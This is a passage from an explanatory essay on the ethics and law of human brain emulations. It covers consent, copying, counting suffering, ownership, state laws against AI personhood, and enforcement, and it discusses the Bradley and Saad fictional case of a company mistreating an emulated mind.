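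The rule requires very little in simple cases. Sandberg recalls realising that a small artificial network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was stepping on, but also that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. An emulated fly would be owed only what people owe to flies. An emulated mouse would be owed more, but its operators could also give it care that no vet can give a real one. Gizmodo mentions virtual painkillers, which could block simulated pain signals without a drug's side effects.

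Giving an emulation the same legal protection as the original might not protect it much, however. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most, and that some scholars think officials don't enforce the rest of it enough.

Sandberg's rule also assumes that an emulation's capacities won't exceed the original's, but those of a badly tuned emulation might. Bradley and Saad describe "alien harms", which no human could undergo or even imagine. An emulation with a few wrong settings could enter a state that no mouse or person has ever been in, and researchers couldn't use the original as a guide to it.

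Early human emulations would probably be confused, impaired or in distress. Inverse quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning in *Being No One* that ethics committees have overlooked what the first conscious machines might be like. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium on research that might produce artificial experience, because it could set off a "suffering explosion" that nobody could measure or stop.

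It is hard to see how a committee could approve the first human emulation under the ordinary standards of medical research. No committee would allow an experiment likely to leave a healthy volunteer disoriented and terrified. Doctors sometimes try dangerous treatments on dying patients who have no other hope, but that exception exists because the patient might benefit. Many theories of identity imply that the patient would already be dead and so could not benefit from the emulation.

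### A mind made from thousands of scans

Bradley and Saad use a fictional case to show how much could go wrong. In 2080 a company called OpenMind combines brain scans of thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. At first her mind is an incoherent average of the volunteers' minds. She reaches something like dreaming or psychosis after several million years' worth of processing, and can think clearly after about another million.

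OpenMind then makes her safe and useful. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her until she stops making the wrong choices. This stage takes about 10 million subjective years but just under two calendar years, which is more than 5 million subjective years per calendar year. A single computer the size of a brain probably couldn't run that fast, but the company could reach the same total by running many instances at once. After another 10 billion subjective years of testing on copies of her, OpenMind puts her on the market.

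Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind probably wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It works her without pay, confines her, deliberately limits her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They claim that a company could easily commit any of these wrongs while trying to make an emulation safe, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all of them.

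Emma isn't an upload of anybody, but the first emulated human may well resemble her, since Schons expects modellers to combine data from many people. Someone who uploaded a dying patient for the patient's own sake would have no reason to brainwash her or put her to work, but would still have to get the model right by trial and error. The patient's family would meet only the final version, but each failed attempt before it might be a frightened mind that remembered being the patient.

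A company might say that the final upload's long and happy life makes up for the failures. Bradley and Saad reply that nobody can repair a wrong to one person by being generous to a stranger. This reply is strongest if each failed version was a separate person. Someone who thinks all the versions were the same patient could compare the failures to a painful course of treatment, but the versions that suffered still never enjoyed the result.

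### Can someone agree on an upload's behalf?

Suppose Ann signs a form before her scan accepting every risk. If the upload is a different person, she has accepted those risks on someone else's behalf. Parents also accept risks for another person when they have a child, but they are supposed to act for the child's good, and they can't sign a contract that commits the child to work for a company forever.

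Chomanski argues that creating an emulation makes it vulnerable without its consent. An airline passenger also depends on strangers to stay alive, but chose to board. The argument assumes that the upload is a new person. If someone who chose to be uploaded survives as the upload, they did consent, although they did so before they could know what life as an upload would be like.

Asking a mind for consent after creating it doesn't fully solve the problem. Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind could not have obtained Emma's consent to the process that produced the Emma who consents. To consent, she would also have to know what was being done to her, which is impossible if the company's safety tests depend on deceiving her. As her mind changed, an earlier agreement might no longer reflect what she wanted. They add that doctors demand much stronger evidence of consent from someone giving a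 kidney to a stranger than from someone having a routine procedure, because the donation benefits someone else.

Ann's signature could reasonably count as permission to wake the upload once, in comfortable conditions, and ask it what it wants. Her signature should not authorise copies, experiments or work. The thousands of volunteers in the Emma story were all eager to be scanned, but none of them had to live through what followed.

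### Copies made for work

OpenMind discovers that Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. It therefore keeps resetting her to that moment. For research, it lets her split a problem into parts and give each part to a copy that lasts only long enough to solve it.

Wages would be of little use to a worker who exists for only an afternoon. Paying the original person instead would be like paying one twin for the other's work, unless the original and all the copies are one person. Bradley and Saad also doubt that pay would be enough for Emma, because her employer controls her completely and has shaped her attitude to the job. A copy of a real person would at least start with that person's values, but an employer could still scan thousands of people and keep only the ones who never complained.

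Uploads might also want to copy themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that wants the largest possible clan, as do all its copies. If the clan doubled every hour, one upload would become almost 17 million within a day. Modern societies generally let people decide how many children to have, and rich ones support children whose parents can't. No society could let this clan copy itself freely and also support every copy that needed help.

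Uploads' votes would cause similar trouble, because a candidate could win an election by making enough copies of a supporter. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines the broader problem that mass-produced minds could have far stronger claims to resources and influence than humans do. Limits on copying would therefore protect biological people as well as uploads. They would be less unfair than they sound, because a copy that hasn't been made doesn't lose anything.

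### Do two identical pains count twice?

If a company runs the same suffering upload on two machines, with exactly the same inputs, there may be two pains or one pain that happens in two places. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the amount of experience can grow with the number of copies and with the length of the experience, which they calculate as clock time multiplied by computing speed. For n instances that run at speed ratio s for a time t, the total is

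n × s × t.

By this rule, if 1,000 copies running 1,000 times faster than the outside world are in pain for one outside hour, they suffer for a total of 114 years.

*Replication Ethics* (2017) considers how much moral weight multiple emulations of one brain should have, and connects this with the value people place on diversity in other species. Diversity is a plausible reason to prefer two different happy lives to the same life twice, but a poor reason to care less about pain when a second emulation feels it too. A doctor, for example, would not withhold an anaesthetic because another patient was already in exactly the same pain.

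Counting minds by counting the machines that run them is also difficult. Some computers do every calculation twice to catch errors. If an upload ran on one of these, it is unclear whether its headache would count double, and it would be strange if an engineer could halve the suffering by removing a spare processor that made no difference to the result. This puzzle would rarely matter in practice, because two instances stay identical only if all their inputs are identical. Once one hears a door slam and the other doesn't, there are clearly two minds to look after.

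### Is stopping a damaged upload mercy or killing?

A laboratory that has produced an upload in constant distress might want to delete it out of mercy. Bradley and Saad note that OpenMind's best defence for destroying versions of Emma is that going on living would be worse for them. But the company caused their misery, so it would be admitting another wrong by using that defence.

Pausing the upload instead would stop the suffering and leave time for a repair. If the upload can't say what it wants, someone outside the laboratory should decide, since the laboratory may want to hide a failure or save money on storage.

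Storage doesn't settle the matter permanently, though, because pausing a mind counts as treatment only if somebody intends to look for a repair. A laboratory with 10,000 failed uploads it had paused would probably have no plan for most of these patients. Bradley and Saad raise a similar worry about saving backups to avoid destroying anyone, since each backup is another mind that somebody may have to run or destroy later.

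### Who would own an upload?

An uploaded mind would be a file on a machine, and both normally have owners. *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (Marinotti and Lubin, 2021) uses the series *Upload* to show how badly existing law might fit uploaded minds. In the series, Nathan accepts the upload company's terms while dying on a hospital trolley. He gives up his legal personhood, and with it the power to own property, sign contracts or sue. He becomes a product, with his girlfriend as the paying customer.

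Existing copyright law might not help him either. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings. In 2020 a Chinese court ruled that stories written by a program called Dreamwriter were protected by copyright, but it gave the rights to Tencent, the company that created the program. In the series, Horizen likewise owns everything its residents make.

Marinotti and Lubin think that Horizen's contract would hold up under current California law. To escape a take-it-or-leave-it contract in California, a person has to show both that they had no bargaining power and that the terms are overly harsh or one-sided. They argue that a court would not see harsh treatment of an upload as unfair, because it would not see the upload as a person. But Nathan was a living person when he signed, and a judge could find that the terms were grossly unfair to him. Somebody would still have to bring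 the case, and his girlfriend controls the account.

The series also shows why having other companies to choose from is not enough. Bhargava's *Upload* describes an episode in which Nathan's mother carries him on a hard disk to cheaper afterlives. None is as good as Horizen's, and when his girlfriend finds out, she says, "he's my property". An upload can move only if it has the right to take its own file and the old provider has to delete any copies it keeps.

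If uploads were property, a bankrupt provider's creditors could sell them. The buyer might want to collect their fees or put them to work, for example as accountants. Someone would also have to keep paying for power and repairs. Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, argues that if people have a duty to keep an artificial mind supplied, and the mind doesn't age, the duty may never end. Gibson leaves uploads out of that discussion, but they would not age either.

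A dedicated fund would make this duty easier to meet. If an upload cost $10,000 a year to run and the fund earned 2% a year after inflation, $500,000 would pay for it indefinitely. Running the upload ten times faster would require a fund about ten times as large. A law could also require a failing provider to pause its uploads and transfer them to another provider, which would be far better than deleting them.

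Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests that an emulated person should own the hardware it runs on, or have legal protection for it, because the hardware is in a sense its body. He also proposes strict privacy, encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Ownership would stop creditors from seizing the machine, but someone who copied the emulation's file could run it on another one.

### Would an upload inherit the dead person's rights?

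Death normally ends a person's legal rights and passes their property to their heirs. An upload could keep Ann's house only if a court ruled either that she had not died or that the upload was entitled to inherit from her. The first ruling would be awkward if Ann lived for a few days after the scan, because two people would then own the same house. The second would require the upload to be a legal person.

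Ann could leave her money to human trustees and instruct them to spend it on running the upload. Many American states already allow something similar for pets. The trust could pay for electricity without a court having to decide who the upload was. But the upload, like a pet, would have no power to dismiss a trustee who neglected it.

### Do the new state laws reach uploads?

Idaho passed the first American law against artificial personhood in 2022. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that owned themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed one in April, as AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026*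 (2026) reports.

The wording matters because none of these legislators seems to have been thinking about uploads. *Idaho Legislation* lists environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects as things that "shall not be granted personhood", but it doesn't define artificial intelligence. An upload's lawyer could argue that a mind copied from a human brain is human intelligence on an artificial machine. The state could reply that a computer is an inanimate object whatever it is running. The lawyer might then say that her client isn't asking to be granted personhood, because he has been a person since birth. That argument would work only if the court agreed that the upload was the same person as the man whose brain was copied.

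Tennessee's bill leaves less room for argument. As filed, it excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the legal meanings of "person", "natural person" and "life", according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). An upload is a software program, so this wording would exclude it even if a court thought it was human in every other way. It could also cause trouble for someone partway through gradual uploading, whose brain was partly computer hardware.

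Cody Maynard, who filed the Oklahoma bill, told reporters that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). That reasoning doesn't fit an upload, which might be someone's mother and would have a character and memories that nobody designed.

The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question permanently. That is slightly too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes, but uploads would have no votes with which to persuade it. Uploads could also be protected without being legal persons. Animals aren't legal persons, yet cruelty to them can be a crime, and a state could similarly make it illegal to torture an upload without letting the upload own property. Uploads would be worst off if companies could legally create and own them, they could not sue, and no cruelty law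 covered them. A state could create this situation by accident if it only passed a law like Tennessee's.

### How could anyone enforce the rules?

Chomanski thinks the problem is mainly one of designing institutions. He starts by defining one being as vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. An upload fits this description in almost every respect. Making it less vulnerable means adding suppliers, reducing the needs that only an operator can meet, or limiting the operator's freedom to refuse.

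| Protection | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood | Let an upload own property, make contracts and sue | The upload has to be able to reach a court |
| Guardian | Let someone outside act for the upload | The operator can deceive the guardian |
| Licences and inspection | Exclude unfit operators and look for abuse | Inspectors can't visit computers they don't know about |
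| Limits on copies and speed | Reduce the harm possible before anyone notices | A thief would ignore them |
| Competing providers | Let an upload leave a bad operator | The upload needs money and control of its file |
| Temporary ban on human emulation | Prevent the harm altogether | Dying people have to wait, and some operators may break the law |

Chomanski is pessimistic about licences and official inspectors, because the people who run them can be selfish or ignorant too. Companies that wanted to create emulations could lobby whoever issued the licences. He cites several studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's well-being, and he finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. These concerns are a good reason not to rely on a single agency, but they are weaker evidence against having inspectors at all, because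 the effects of such bodies are hard to measure.

He prefers competition. Uploads could earn money and hire protection agencies, which would look for mistreated uploads because each one would be a possible customer. Or uploads could choose their citizenship, and countries would compete for their taxes. Outsiders could sue on behalf of uploads that couldn't speak for themselves, keeping part of the damages, although he admits that this would give the outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse.

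Competition would work well for an upload with savings, a good lawyer and a connection to the outside world. It would do little for Greta's copy, which has none of these, or for an upload whose operator edits it to be satisfied. The uploads in most danger would be the least able to switch operators, so they need someone who is obliged to look for them even when there is no profit in it.

Inspections would protect uploads much better if the law also limited speed and copying. If inspectors visited once a month, a single upload running at ordinary speed could suffer for at most a month between visits. At 1,000 times that speed, it could suffer for 83 years, and 1,000 such copies could suffer for a total of 83,000 years. But a speed limit should not become a way to punish the poor. Gizmodo raises the question of whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time, so that it could keep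 up with its family. Such a right would require a minimum speed as well as a maximum.

A temporary ban on human emulation would be the safest choice while none of these protections exists. Bradley and Saad similarly want developers to delay creating minds like Emma until they have resolved the ethical problems. Chomanski opposes outlawing emulation because a ban would lose its possible benefits and could create a black market run by unscrupulous people. But many dying people who want to upload could have their brains preserved and wait out a temporary ban, with some added risk that the storage would fail.

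The black market would also be small at first. By Schons's figures, even a simple model of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs, which are hard to hide. That will change as computers get cheaper. A working file could also be copied to any country that hasn't banned it, so legislators would have to act before anyone makes the first one.
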